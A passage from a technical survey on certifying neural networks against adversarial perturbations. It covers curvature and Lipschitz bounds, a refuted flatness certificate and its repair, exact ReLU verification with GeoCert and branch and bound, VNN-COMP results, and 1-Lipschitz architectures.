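Boundaries were already known to be nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Jetley, Lord and Torr, in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, credit Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with the finding and build on it. For each class, they used *DeepFool* to move images from other classes to the boundary with that class and computed the Hessian of the score difference there. They then averaged the Hessians over all the images and took the eigenvectors of the average. Moving images along the flat directions barely changed the scores over a wide range.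 When they projected the images onto a small number of the most curved directions, the networks in many cases kept most of their accuracy. Attacks concentrated on the same directions. They obtained much the same ranking of directions from *DeepFool* perturbations alone, without second derivatives.

Averaging the Hessians suits their aim of finding directions that many images share. It would be a poor basis for a radius, because curvatures of +50 at one image and −50 at another along the same direction average to zero.

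The curvature rate, λ, measures how the size of a network's loss derivatives changes with their order. In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) differentiates the loss several times along sampled input directions, then calculates λ as the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the derivative's size against its order, usually from the first derivative to the fourth. On Two Moons, a two-dimensional toy problem, 40 networks trained on clean data had an average λ of 1.98, with no significant correlation between λ and test error. On handwritten digits, the worse networks had a lower λ, about −4.5 when 40% of the training labels were wrong compared with about −3.0 for clean data.

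The estimate barely changed when Poschl varied the number of directions from two to eight, but it rose from 1.39 to 1.63 to 1.82 as the highest derivative went from third to fifth order. Poschl attributes this to growth that is not perfectly constant. But the Two Moons networks use tanh, whose derivatives eventually grow factorially, and the limit that defines λ is infinite for such a function. λ also does not give a curvature bound K. Multiplying a function by 1,000 raises every point on the fitted line equally, so λ stays the same while the curvature becomes 1,000 times larger.

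### The worst direction anywhere in the ball

A curvature bound K for a ball around x has to cover every direction at every point in the ball, and random directions usually miss the largest values. Suppose the Hessian H of a 3,072-input margin has one eigenvalue of 100 at some point and the rest are zero. The average of vᵀHv over random unit directions v is 100/3,072, or about 0.03. Even the largest value among 1,000 random directions would typically be about 0.4. An attacker can follow the gradient instead of sampling directions at random. Positive and negative curvatures also cancel in a mean over eigenvalues, and Paiton and colleagues found both at every boundary point.

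Power iteration finds the direction of greatest curvature at only one point, so a radius computed from that curvature can be too large. For example, the tanh margin has curvature 0.136 at t = 2. Using this value as K gives a lower bound of 0.964 − 0.071r − 0.068r² on the margin after a change of length r, which stays positive up to r = 3.28. But the true distance to the decision boundary is 2, so this radius is wrong. The proven global value of K = 0.770 gives a sound radius of 1.49.

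Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) observed the same pattern in trained image classifiers in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, using a measure based on the curvature of the loss. The measure rose as an attack proceeded, peaked at the decision boundary and fell almost to zero on the far side, where the network was confidently wrong. In another experiment, they multiplied the last layer's weights by factors of up to 50, which does not move the decision boundary. At the largest factor, the loss stayed almost constant along an attack's path and then rose steeply. The loss of such a network looks very flat at the original input, although an attacker needs no larger a change to the input than before to cross the boundary.

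A certificate needs an upper bound on the maximum curvature, but the largest curvature found by sampling is only a lower bound. More samples can bring it closer to the true maximum, but it remains a lower bound.

### A certificate refuted by a small perturbation

Walter and colleagues also derived a robustness radius from their measure, and Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, proved it unsound. The certificate concerns the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Within the radius, the loss should rise by no more than a chosen tolerance. (If the loss stays below log 2, the correct class keeps more than half the probability and the answer cannot change.)

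The derivation divides the network into a feature map φ, which is everything up to the last hidden layer, and a final weight matrix W. Because W multiplies φ(x), a change in the features has the same effect as a suitable change in W. Walter and colleagues therefore expand the loss in W and obtain a first-order term, a second-order term and a remainder. They bound the second-order term with the flatness measure

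F = ‖W‖² ‖φ(x)‖² Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so they drop the first-order term. What remains is

loss increase ≤ (L²F / 2r²) ‖δ‖² + (kmL⁶ / 24r³) ‖δ‖³,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of φ, r is a lower limit on ‖φ(x)‖, k is the number of classes and m the number of features. Walter and colleagues say that they do not intend the bound as a practically tight guarantee. A certificate may be loose, but it has to be sound.

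The error comes from the dropped term. Training minimises the average loss, and at its minimum the gradients of the individual examples cancel without being zero. Opazo's counterexample has two classes, a single feature φ(x) = x and three training examples at x = 1, two in class 1 and one in class 0. The best possible weights are 0 and log 2, which give class 1 a probability of 2/3. Changing x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss of a class 1 example by 0.00232, but the formula's bound is 0.000011, less than a two-hundredth of that. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the certified radius is 0.0299, yet a perturbation of only 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

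The predicted class does not change in this example, because the decision boundary is at x = 0, but the certificate's guarantee about the loss fails. The certificate accounts for curvature and ignores the gradient. For small perturbations, this is worse than keeping the gradient and ignoring curvature, as the flat distance does, because the first-order term dominates.

A second fault is that the measure can change when the classifier's probabilities do not. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but it changes ‖W‖² and can make F arbitrarily large. Even the common convention of setting one class's row to zero doubles F on average, compared with rows that average to zero. A larger F shrinks the radius, so this does not make a certificate false, but two copies of the same classifier can receive different radii. The effect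 was small in the five ResNets that Opazo trained end to end, where F began 10% to 12% above its minimum and approached it during training.

The repaired bound keeps the first-order term and uses only differences between rows. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D the largest distance between any two rows of W. For any change d in the features,

loss increase ≤ ‖g‖ ‖d‖ + (D²/8) ‖d‖².

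The second term rests on a proven curvature bound. In any direction of length 1, the second derivative of the loss is the variance of one number per class, weighted by the class probabilities. These numbers span a range of at most D, and the variance of anything confined to such a range is at most D²/4. This holds at every point of feature space, so no sampling is involved. Solving for a tolerance τ gives

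certified feature radius = 2τ / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²τ/2)),

and dividing by L gives a radius for the input. In the counterexample the result is 0.00043, about 70 times smaller than the refuted radius and almost exactly the true limit.

Opazo then tested both expressions on the five ResNets using 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, changing the features in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The table gives medians.

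| Length of the change as a share of feature length | Dropped term divided by quadratic term | Repaired bound divided by actual increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 38 |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the radius from curvature alone allowed too large a loss increase for 24% of network-image pairs. The repaired bound held in every case but became loose as the changes grew. These tests were in feature space. A radius for images also needs a proven L, and the radius shrinks as L grows.

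### Checks for a reviewer

Judging a radius that relies on curvature requires knowing which function the curvature belongs to, because the loss can be curved where the margin f is not. For ReLU networks, *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives a formula for the loss's input Hessian that contains only the gradients of the scores and the class probabilities. With two classes of probability p and 1 − p, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖∇f‖². For the same gradient, this is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. A low value may therefore reflect only the network's confidence, and it contains no information about the creases between the network's linear regions.

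The derivatives must also be with respect to the inputs. Yu and colleagues relate robustness to second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every score unchanged but changes the second derivatives with respect to those weights by a factor of four. Weight curvature can be used in a certificate only through a proven link to the inputs, such as the Lipschitz constant in Opazo's repair.

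A curvature bound must hold along every straight path from the input to a point in the certified ball, so a bound K proven only within distance 0.5 of the input cannot support a certified radius of 0.8. If a ReLU network's activation has been replaced, the reviewer also needs to know whether the claim is about the original network or the modified one.

Finally, the reviewer should ask whether K is a proven bound or the largest value in a sample. Samples are still useful for checking a proven bound. If the claimed bound is K = 5 and power iteration finds a curvature of 8 anywhere in the region, the bound is wrong. If the proven bound is K = 500 and a thorough search finds a maximum of 5, the true maximum is between 5 and 500, and a tighter calculation might enlarge the radius considerably.

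## Exact certificates for ReLU networks, which are flat in pieces

Sampling almost always misses the creases of a ReLU network, but we can calculate exactly where they lie. Each hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). The neuron is on where z is positive and off where z is negative. As long as no neuron switches, each ReLU either always copies its input or always outputs zero, so the network is a chain of linear maps. The margin then has the form f(x) = w·x + b, with a constant gradient and zero Hessian.

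The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a linear region. Within it each z is also a linear function of x, so each neuron adds one linear inequality, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, and together these make the region a convex polytope, a shape with flat walls. Each wall is part of a crease, where a neuron switches and the gradient can jump. Up to the first crease, the plane used for the flat distance matches the margin exactly.

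### The distance to the nearest crease

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, calculate how far an input can move before any neuron switches. Their purpose was to find regions where the gradient provably stays the same, since unstable gradients make explanations of a network's answers unreliable. The distance is

c = minimum over all hidden neurons j of |zⱼ(x)| / ‖∇zⱼ(x)‖.

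Each term is a flat distance, with the neuron's value in place of the margin. A crease from a deeper layer bends where it meets an earlier crease, so its term may be wrong beyond the current region. The smallest term is still exact, because no other crease is nearer. Combining it with the flat distance gives a robustness certificate:

certified radius = min(c, f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖),

where the second term is the smallest flat distance over all rival classes. If the flat distance is the smaller of the two, it is the true distance. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the same comparison to prove that adversarial examples exist: its theorem requires the region to extend beyond a perturbation slightly longer than the flat distance.

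If the nearest crease is closer, c is a sound radius but may be very loose. A single neuron with a value near zero makes c almost zero, even if the gradient barely changes at its crease. The certificate corrects the error in the previous section's one-dimensional ReLU example, where the flat distance was 10 and the true distance was 1.09. The crease there is at distance 1, so the certified radius is 1.

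One forward pass gives every neuron's value, but the gradients take more computation. Lee and colleagues compute them exactly by running altered inputs through the network in parallel, roughly one per input dimension. For 299 × 299 photographs with three colour channels, they train with a random subset of these inputs, which gives an estimate rather than a certificate.

They give the closed formula only for the l2 norm. For l1 they check the corners of the ball, but call the same check intractable for l∞, where the number of corners grows exponentially with the dimension. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) shows that the formula works for every lp norm with p ≥ 1 if the gradient is measured in the dual norm.

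### A network with two neurons

Take the margin

f(x₁, x₂) = 5 − 4 max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂ + 2)

at the input (0, 0), where it equals 3. The creases are the lines x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, which divide the plane into four linear regions.

| Region | First neuron | Second neuron | Margin | Decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 1, x₂ > −2 (contains the input) | off | on | 3 − x₂ | x₂ = 3 |
| x₁ > 1, x₂ > −2 | on | on | 7 − 4x₁ − x₂ | 4x₁ + x₂ = 7 |
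| x₁ > 1, x₂ < −2 | on | off | 9 − 4x₁ | x₁ = 2.25 |
| x₁ < 1, x₂ < −2 | off | off | 5 | none |

The gradient at the input is (0, −1), so the flat distance is 3. The creases are 1 and 2 units away, so the certified radius is 1. The nearest boundary point is in the region to the right, at about (1.65, 0.41), and its distance from the input is 7/√17 ≈ 1.70. The flat distance is unsound because it exceeds this, while the certified radius is sound but only 59% of the true distance.

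### GeoCert

Finding the true distance requires continuing past the first crease. GeoCert, the algorithm of Jordan and colleagues, does this one region at a time. It works with facets, the flat pieces of a region's edge. Most facets are pieces of creases, but if the decision boundary passes through a region, the piece inside that region is also a facet.

1. Find the region that contains the input. Calculate the distance from the input to each of its facets and put the facets in a queue, nearest first.
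2. Take the nearest facet out of the queue.
3. If it belongs to the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the true distance.
4. Otherwise, cross it into the next region. If that region is new, add its other facets to the queue. Then return to step 2.

In the example, the queue starts with the crease x₁ = 1 at distance 1, the crease x₂ = −2 at distance 2 and the boundary x₂ = 3 at distance 3. GeoCert removes the first crease and enters the region to the right. This adds a piece of boundary at distance 1.70 and the right-hand part of the crease x₂ = −2, whose nearest point is the corner (1, −2) at distance 2.24. The new piece of boundary is now the nearest facet in the queue, so the algorithm stops after opening two of the four regions.

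The corner shows why the distance to a facet is harder to compute than the distance to a crease. The line x₂ = −2 is 2 units from the input, but the facet is only part of that line, so it can be farther away. Finding the nearest point of a facet requires a small quadratic program for the l2 norm, or a linear program for l1 or l∞.

The first boundary facet that GeoCert takes out of its queue is the nearest one because distances never decrease from one step to the next. A straight line from the input to any point in an unopened region must leave the opened regions through a facet already in the queue, and that facet is no farther away than the point. A newly opened region therefore cannot contain a facet nearer than the one just crossed.

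The search also depends on how the regions fit together. Jordan and colleagues prove that they form a polyhedral complex, in which the intersection of any two touching regions is a face of both. Each facet separates at most two regions, and for almost all weights exactly one neuron switches there. The outer boundary has at most as many facets as there are inequalities describing the regions. If polytopes overlap arbitrarily, the number of convex pieces in their boundary can be exponential in the dimension.

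At every step, the smallest distance in the queue is a sound radius, so a user can stop GeoCert early and still have a certificate. In the example, the certified radius is 1 at the start and 1.70 after one step.

A Lipschitz constant L of the margin can speed up the search. Instead of ordering facets by distance alone, GeoCert can order them by the smallest value on the facet of

‖y − x‖ + f(y)/L.

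The second term is the least additional distance needed to get from y to the boundary. In the example L = √17, and the ordering value rises from 1 to 1.70 for the crease x₁ = 1 and from 2 to 3.21 for the crease x₂ = −2. The first crease's value now equals the true distance to the boundary, before the search has crossed that crease. In a larger network this ordering keeps the search away from directions in which the margin is still large, and the first certified radius is at least f(x)/L. A known adversarial example also helps, because GeoCert can ignore every facet farther away than the example.

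### Experiments with GeoCert

Jordan and colleagues tested two fully connected networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. One has hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 neurons, and the other has two hidden layers of 20. They compared GeoCert with Fast-Lip, which divides the margin by a local Lipschitz bound, and with mixed-integer programming (MIP), which represents each neuron's on/off state as a 0-or-1 variable. The table gives averages over 128 images. Fast-Lip took about a hundredth of a second per image.

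| Hidden neurons | Norm | Fast-Lip radius | Exact distance | GeoCert time | MIP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | l2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 | l2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |
| 70 | l∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 | l∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |

The exact l2 distances are about 21% larger than the Fast-Lip radii, and the l∞ distances about 41% larger. MIP found the same distances faster than GeoCert in all four cases. GeoCert took longer on the smaller network, so the number of neurons is a poor predictor of its running time. With plain distance ordering, the search has to open every region that meets the ball, and the number of these regions depends on where the creases lie.

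A second test used a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and a limit of 300 seconds, which was too short for either exact method to finish. For the five images reported, GeoCert raised the Fast-Lip radius by between 3% and 28%, for example from 1.871 to 2.402, and gave a larger radius than MIP on all five. The comparison with MIP favours GeoCert, because MIP tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and so could not have returned 2.4 at any speed.

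Exact distances also show how much attacks overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The adversarial examples that GeoCert found were on average 31.6% closer to the original image than those from the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong optimisation-based method.

### Why exact verification is hard

A network with n hidden neurons has 2ⁿ possible on/off patterns. Not all of them occur, but a very large number can. In the 40-neuron network, the first layer has 20 neurons and the input has 784 dimensions. Unless the weights are specially arranged, that layer alone divides the input space into 2²⁰ regions, or about a million.

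A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty altogether. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) notes that exact verification, which is NP-complete, takes exponential time in the worst case. Jordan and colleagues cite the proof of NP-completeness for the l∞ norm and a result that even approximating the distance is hard in the l1 norm.

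*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT problems as ReLU networks. 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. One half of the network's single hidden layer evaluates the conditions, and the other half rules out inputs that are not 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem. But a problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easy instances, and four tools solved all 100 of the competition's 3-SAT instances, which had up to 100 variables.

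### Splitting only where necessary

GeoCert works outwards from the input. Most complete verifiers, which can settle any query given enough time, instead start with the whole ball and divide it, a method called branch and bound. The verifier first bounds every neuron's value over the ball. A neuron that stays on or off throughout can be left as it is. For each of the others, the verifier replaces the ReLU with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between those bounds. This replacement still allows every output of the real network, so a positive minimum margin certifies the real network, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains. If the minimum is not positive, the verifier splits the ball at one neuron's crease and repeats the calculation on each part.

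Suppose we want to check the radius 1.6 in the two-neuron example. The second neuron is on throughout the ball, but the first may be on or off. If we replace the first neuron's ReLU with its convex hull, the lowest possible margin is −0.2, so we can't certify the radius this way. If we instead split the ball at x₁ = 1, the margin is at least 1.4 on the left and 0.40 on the right, so one split certifies the radius.

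Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) build a general framework on this principle in *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks*. The number of linear pieces in a network can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so their method does not expand them all in advance. It adds a neuron's crease only inside the cell under examination, and only when the current bounds cannot settle the neuron's sign there. It keeps lower and upper bounds on the output throughout, and the two meet on a cell once the output is linear there. Each split adds one cell, so limiting the number of splits also limits the memory required. If the method reaches that limit before it can decide, it returns "unknown" with valid bounds.

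The stopping rule in the printed algorithm lacks a check that implementations need. The algorithm reports a counterexample only if the upper bound is negative, which means that the network misclassifies the entire cell. This condition never holds if the decision boundary crosses a cell on which the margin is already linear. The accompanying text gives the missing check, which is to compute the exact minimum of the margin on the cell and report a counterexample if that minimum is negative.

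The experiments are small and do not measure certified radii. On 9,760 digit images, the linear pieces extracted from a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons matched the network's output to about one part in a million. A simple attack succeeded on all 50 images with the steepest pieces and on 14% of the 50 with the flattest. This supports using the local slope as a warning sign, but does not show how the method's speed compares with that of established verifiers.

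### What complete verifiers can handle

The most recent comparison is the 2026 competition, which had 13 tools and 3,373 queries in its main track. Each query was to determine whether a stated property holds for a given network. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of them correctly, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that its developers added a way that year to discard parts of a cell that bounds already rule out. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second in 2026 with 92%. Both tools combine branch and bound with fast bound calculations on graphics processors.

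The table shows the best result on several benchmarks with ReLU networks. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Average time limit | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Small images, 7 layers of 250 neurons | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 30 s | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
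| TinyImageNet photographs, residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 89% |
| ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 20 min | 100% |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a query is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 queries allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few neurons undecided. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, by contrast, the benchmark organisers removed images that a simple bound could already certify, so the success rate on ordinary test images would be higher.

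Results on complete test sets are more informative for anyone reporting certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six convolutional image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network, and 5% of the 60,000 queries still timed out. The timeout rate was highest, at 14.3%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network at an l∞ radius of 2/255. Its certified accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 66.0% for a narrower network with a timeout rate of 6.6%. If every undecided image were robust, these accuracies would rise to 74.6% and 72.6%, so the results don't show which network is more robust.

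These image queries also use boxes, in which each pixel may change by up to a fixed amount, whereas most geometric certificates use l2 balls. The largest l2 ball inside a box that allows changes of up to 2/255 has a radius of only 2/255, or about 0.008, so success on the competition's boxes is weak evidence about l2 radii such as 0.5. Each query tests only one size, so finding a radius takes a series of queries.

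Software that implements an exact method can still give wrong answers. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such case, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, which can matter very close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is to have proofs that separate software can check.

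### Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation

Since exact verification is expensive, it is tempting to replace each ReLU with softplus and use one of the faster certificates based on second derivatives. But the ReLU network's boundary may be closer than the softplus network's. Take the margin

f(t) = max(0, t) − 0.01

at t = 1. It reaches zero at t = 0.01, so the true distance is 0.99. With softplus at α = 10, the margin reaches zero only at t = −0.23, at a distance of 1.23. A radius of 1.2 would be correct for the softplus network and false for the ReLU network.

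Let E be a proven bound on the difference between the ReLU and softplus margins throughout the ball. If the softplus margin stays above E there, the ReLU margin stays positive. For a single neuron with an output weight of 1, the difference is at most log(2)/α, or 0.069 here. Requiring the softplus margin to stay above 0.069 gives a sound radius of 0.98. In a deep network, later weights can amplify the errors from each layer, so E may be much larger. Raising α reduces E but increases the curvature bound.

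Alternatively, one can deploy the smooth network itself, so that the certificate applies to the deployed function. For two-layer ReLU networks, one can also bound the margin from below by a quadratic function without replacing the activation, as described in the section on computing a curvature bound.

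## Certificates that bound slope and assume nothing about curvature

Exact methods have to track every crease between the input and the decision boundary. A much cheaper certificate ignores the creases and uses one number, the margin's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steeply the margin can fall anywhere. After a change δ,

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − L‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side is positive for every δ shorter than

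certified radius = f(x) / L.

This derivation does not use the Hessian. The radius is sound whether the slope changes gradually, as in a smooth network, or jumps at a crease, as in a ReLU network, because it allows for the steepest slope along the whole path. Its formula is the same as the one for the flat distance, except that it uses the largest gradient norm at any input instead of the gradient norm at the given input, so the radius never exceeds the flat distance.

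The table applies the formula to three margins from earlier sections.

| Margin and input | L | Flat distance | Lipschitz radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(t) at t = 2 | 1 | 13.6 | 0.964 | 2 |
| 1 − 0.1t − 10 max(0, t − 1) at t = 0 | 10.1 | 10 | 0.099 | 1.09 |
| The two-neuron network at (0, 0) | √17 | 3 | 0.73 | 1.70 |

All three radii are sound, and all are less than half the true distance. The second is the loosest because the margin is almost level until t = 1, but the formula applies the later, steeper rate of decrease from the start. A steep slope in one region therefore reduces the certified radius at every point.

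A local Lipschitz constant reduces this loss because it bounds the slope only within the ball being certified. For the tanh margin, the slope within 1.38 of t = 2 is at most 0.70, which gives a certified radius of 1.38. But the constant has to be recomputed for every input. Using the scores before the softmax also helps, as it does with the flat distance. If the tanh comes from applying the softmax to a linear network's scores, the radius is then exactly 2.

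With several classes, the formula for the certified radius depends on which function's slope L bounds. Brau and colleagues use an L that bounds the slope of the whole vector of scores. In the l2 norm, the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector, so the radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L. Leaving out the √2 would overstate every radius by about 41%.

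### Finding the constant

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021, *Pay attention to your loss*), but any upper bound on it gives a sound certificate. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU and tanh both have a constant of 1.

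The product of the layers' norms can be a very loose bound, because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million.

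In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) review tighter methods, such as propagating derivative bounds through the layers and solving relaxed optimisation problems. They also correct two Lipschitz constants from earlier papers, changing the sigmoid's from 1 to 1/4 and the softmax's from 1 to 1/2. The old values kept certificates valid but made the certified radii smaller than necessary. They prove both new values and check them with a numerical search for the largest gradient norm.

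Power iteration is a common way to compute spectral norms, but it underestimates them if it stops early, as it does for curvature. Brau and colleagues warn that the certified radius is then too large, and note that Gram iteration avoids this because it approaches the norm from above. They also report that a formal check of GloRo, a published certifier, uncovered exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

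Like a curvature bound, a Lipschitz constant is little help on its own, because rescaling the scores changes it without changing any prediction, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) note in *The Price of Robustness*. A large margin is equally uninformative without the constant. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image but reaches zero about 0.07 away. A network built to have a known Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

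### Layers with a constant of 1

If every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product of these constants is at most 1 at any depth, and the network is called 1-Lipschitz. The certified radius for an input is the difference between the network's two highest scores, divided by √2. Computing it takes one run of the network and no gradients or search.

A layer that shrinks some directions also satisfies the limit, but many such layers in a row leave only tiny margins. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain them:

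- A penalty during training pushes each matrix W towards WᵀW = I. This gets close to orthogonality but does not guarantee it.
- A formula turns freely trained parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For example, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, train a matrix V and use I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses every vector in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors alone. They call the resulting network BRONet.
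- The optimiser moves only between orthogonal matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use this method to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

Convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, are harder to constrain. BRONet applies its formula to each spatial frequency separately. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

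The activation should also preserve length, which ReLU does not. A stack of 1-Lipschitz ReLU layers without shortcut connections cannot represent the absolute value function. Most designs use MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs, or the absolute value, both of which are piecewise linear. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

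The guarantee depends on how closely the final weights satisfy the constraint. Lai and colleagues warn that two earlier types of layer, SOC and LOT, can have a Lipschitz constant above 1 because they approximate an orthogonal matrix with a truncated series or an iterative method. LipNeXt also truncates a series during training, but it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch. It trains in 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that its constant then depends on the numerical precision of the whole pipeline. If each of 32 layers had a norm of 1.001, the true constant could be as high as 1.03, and the stated radii up to 3% too large. A reviewer can correct for this by computing an upper bound on the norm of each final weight matrix and dividing the stated radii by the product of these bounds.

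### When the radius equals the true distance

The Lipschitz radius is exact if the margin falls at the full rate L along the entire shortest path to the boundary. This holds at every input only if f/L is the signed distance function, which is the distance to the boundary, positive where the classifier is right and negative where it is wrong. The gradient of this function has norm 1 almost everywhere.

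This condition does not restrict the shape of the boundary. For the margin R − ‖x‖ from the first section, the Lipschitz radius is exact at every input, even though no global curvature bound K exists, because the function curvature 1/‖x‖ grows without limit towards the centre of the sphere. Conversely, the Lipschitz radius of tanh(x₁) at x₁ = 2 is less than half the true distance, even though the boundary is flat.

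Any boundary has a signed distance function, which is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. Suppose two inputs x and y are on the same side, and let a be the boundary point nearest to y. The distance from x to the boundary is at most ‖x − a‖, which is at most ‖x − y‖ plus the distance from y to the boundary. The two distances therefore differ by at most ‖x − y‖. If x and y are on opposite sides, the line segment between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to it add up to at most ‖x − y‖. Von Berg and colleagues state the result for any path-connected input space, but the opposite-side case requires the segment to stay inside the space. In a U-shaped space, two tips of opposite class could be 1 apart with signed distances of 1 and −1. The box of possible pixel values is convex, so this problem does not arise there.

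Béthune and colleagues conclude that a limit on the Lipschitz constant does not restrict which classifications are possible. For any two-class classifier whose classes are closed sets, some 1-Lipschitz function with gradient norm 1 almost everywhere assigns the same labels. When that function is the signed distance, the perturbation −f(x)∇f(x) moves x to the nearest boundary point, so the flat distance is exact too. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to approximate the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a jagged, nearly fractal curve.

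Nobody can write down a signed distance classifier for photographs, because the ideal boundary is unknown. *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) approximates one with an architecture designed to keep the gradient norm at 1. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) learns the distance to a single class by training a 1-Lipschitz network to separate examples of that class from artificial points that fill the surrounding space. An approximation that is still 1-Lipschitz gives sound radii, though not exact ones.

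That a suitable function exists does not mean that a given type of network can compute it. Take a one-dimensional boundary that consists of the points −1, 0 and 1. Its signed distance function is

N(t) = t + 1 for t ≤ −½, −t for −½ ≤ t ≤ ½, and t − 1 for t ≥ ½.

Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, prove that no network made of 1-Lipschitz linear layers and MaxMin, ReLU or absolute value activations can compute N, a piecewise linear function shaped like the letter. In their experiments, MaxMin networks could not approximate it well even between −3 and 3. They propose an N-shaped activation with three linear pieces. Networks that use it can express every one-dimensional 1-Lipschitz function with finitely many linear pieces, but no piecewise linear activation is enough to do this in more than one dimension.

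### A right-angled corner

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, traces this to corners in the boundary. Take the margin

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂),

which two MaxMin neurons can compute and which has L = 1. It is negative where both coordinates are negative and positive in the other three quadrants, so its boundary is a right angle with its corner at the origin. At (2, −1) the nearest boundary point is on a straight side, and the certified radius of 2 is exact. At (3, 4) the nearest boundary point is the corner. The true distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, but the certified radius is 4. At (1, 1) the true distance is 1.41 and the certified radius is 1, or 71% of it.

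Now suppose we want to certify a radius of 1. The inputs exactly 1 away from the boundary form two straight lines joined by a quarter circle around the corner. The inputs with a certified radius of exactly 1 form two straight lines that meet at (1, 1). The points between the quarter circle and (1, 1) are robust at this radius but not certified. They make up 21% of the unit square next to the corner.

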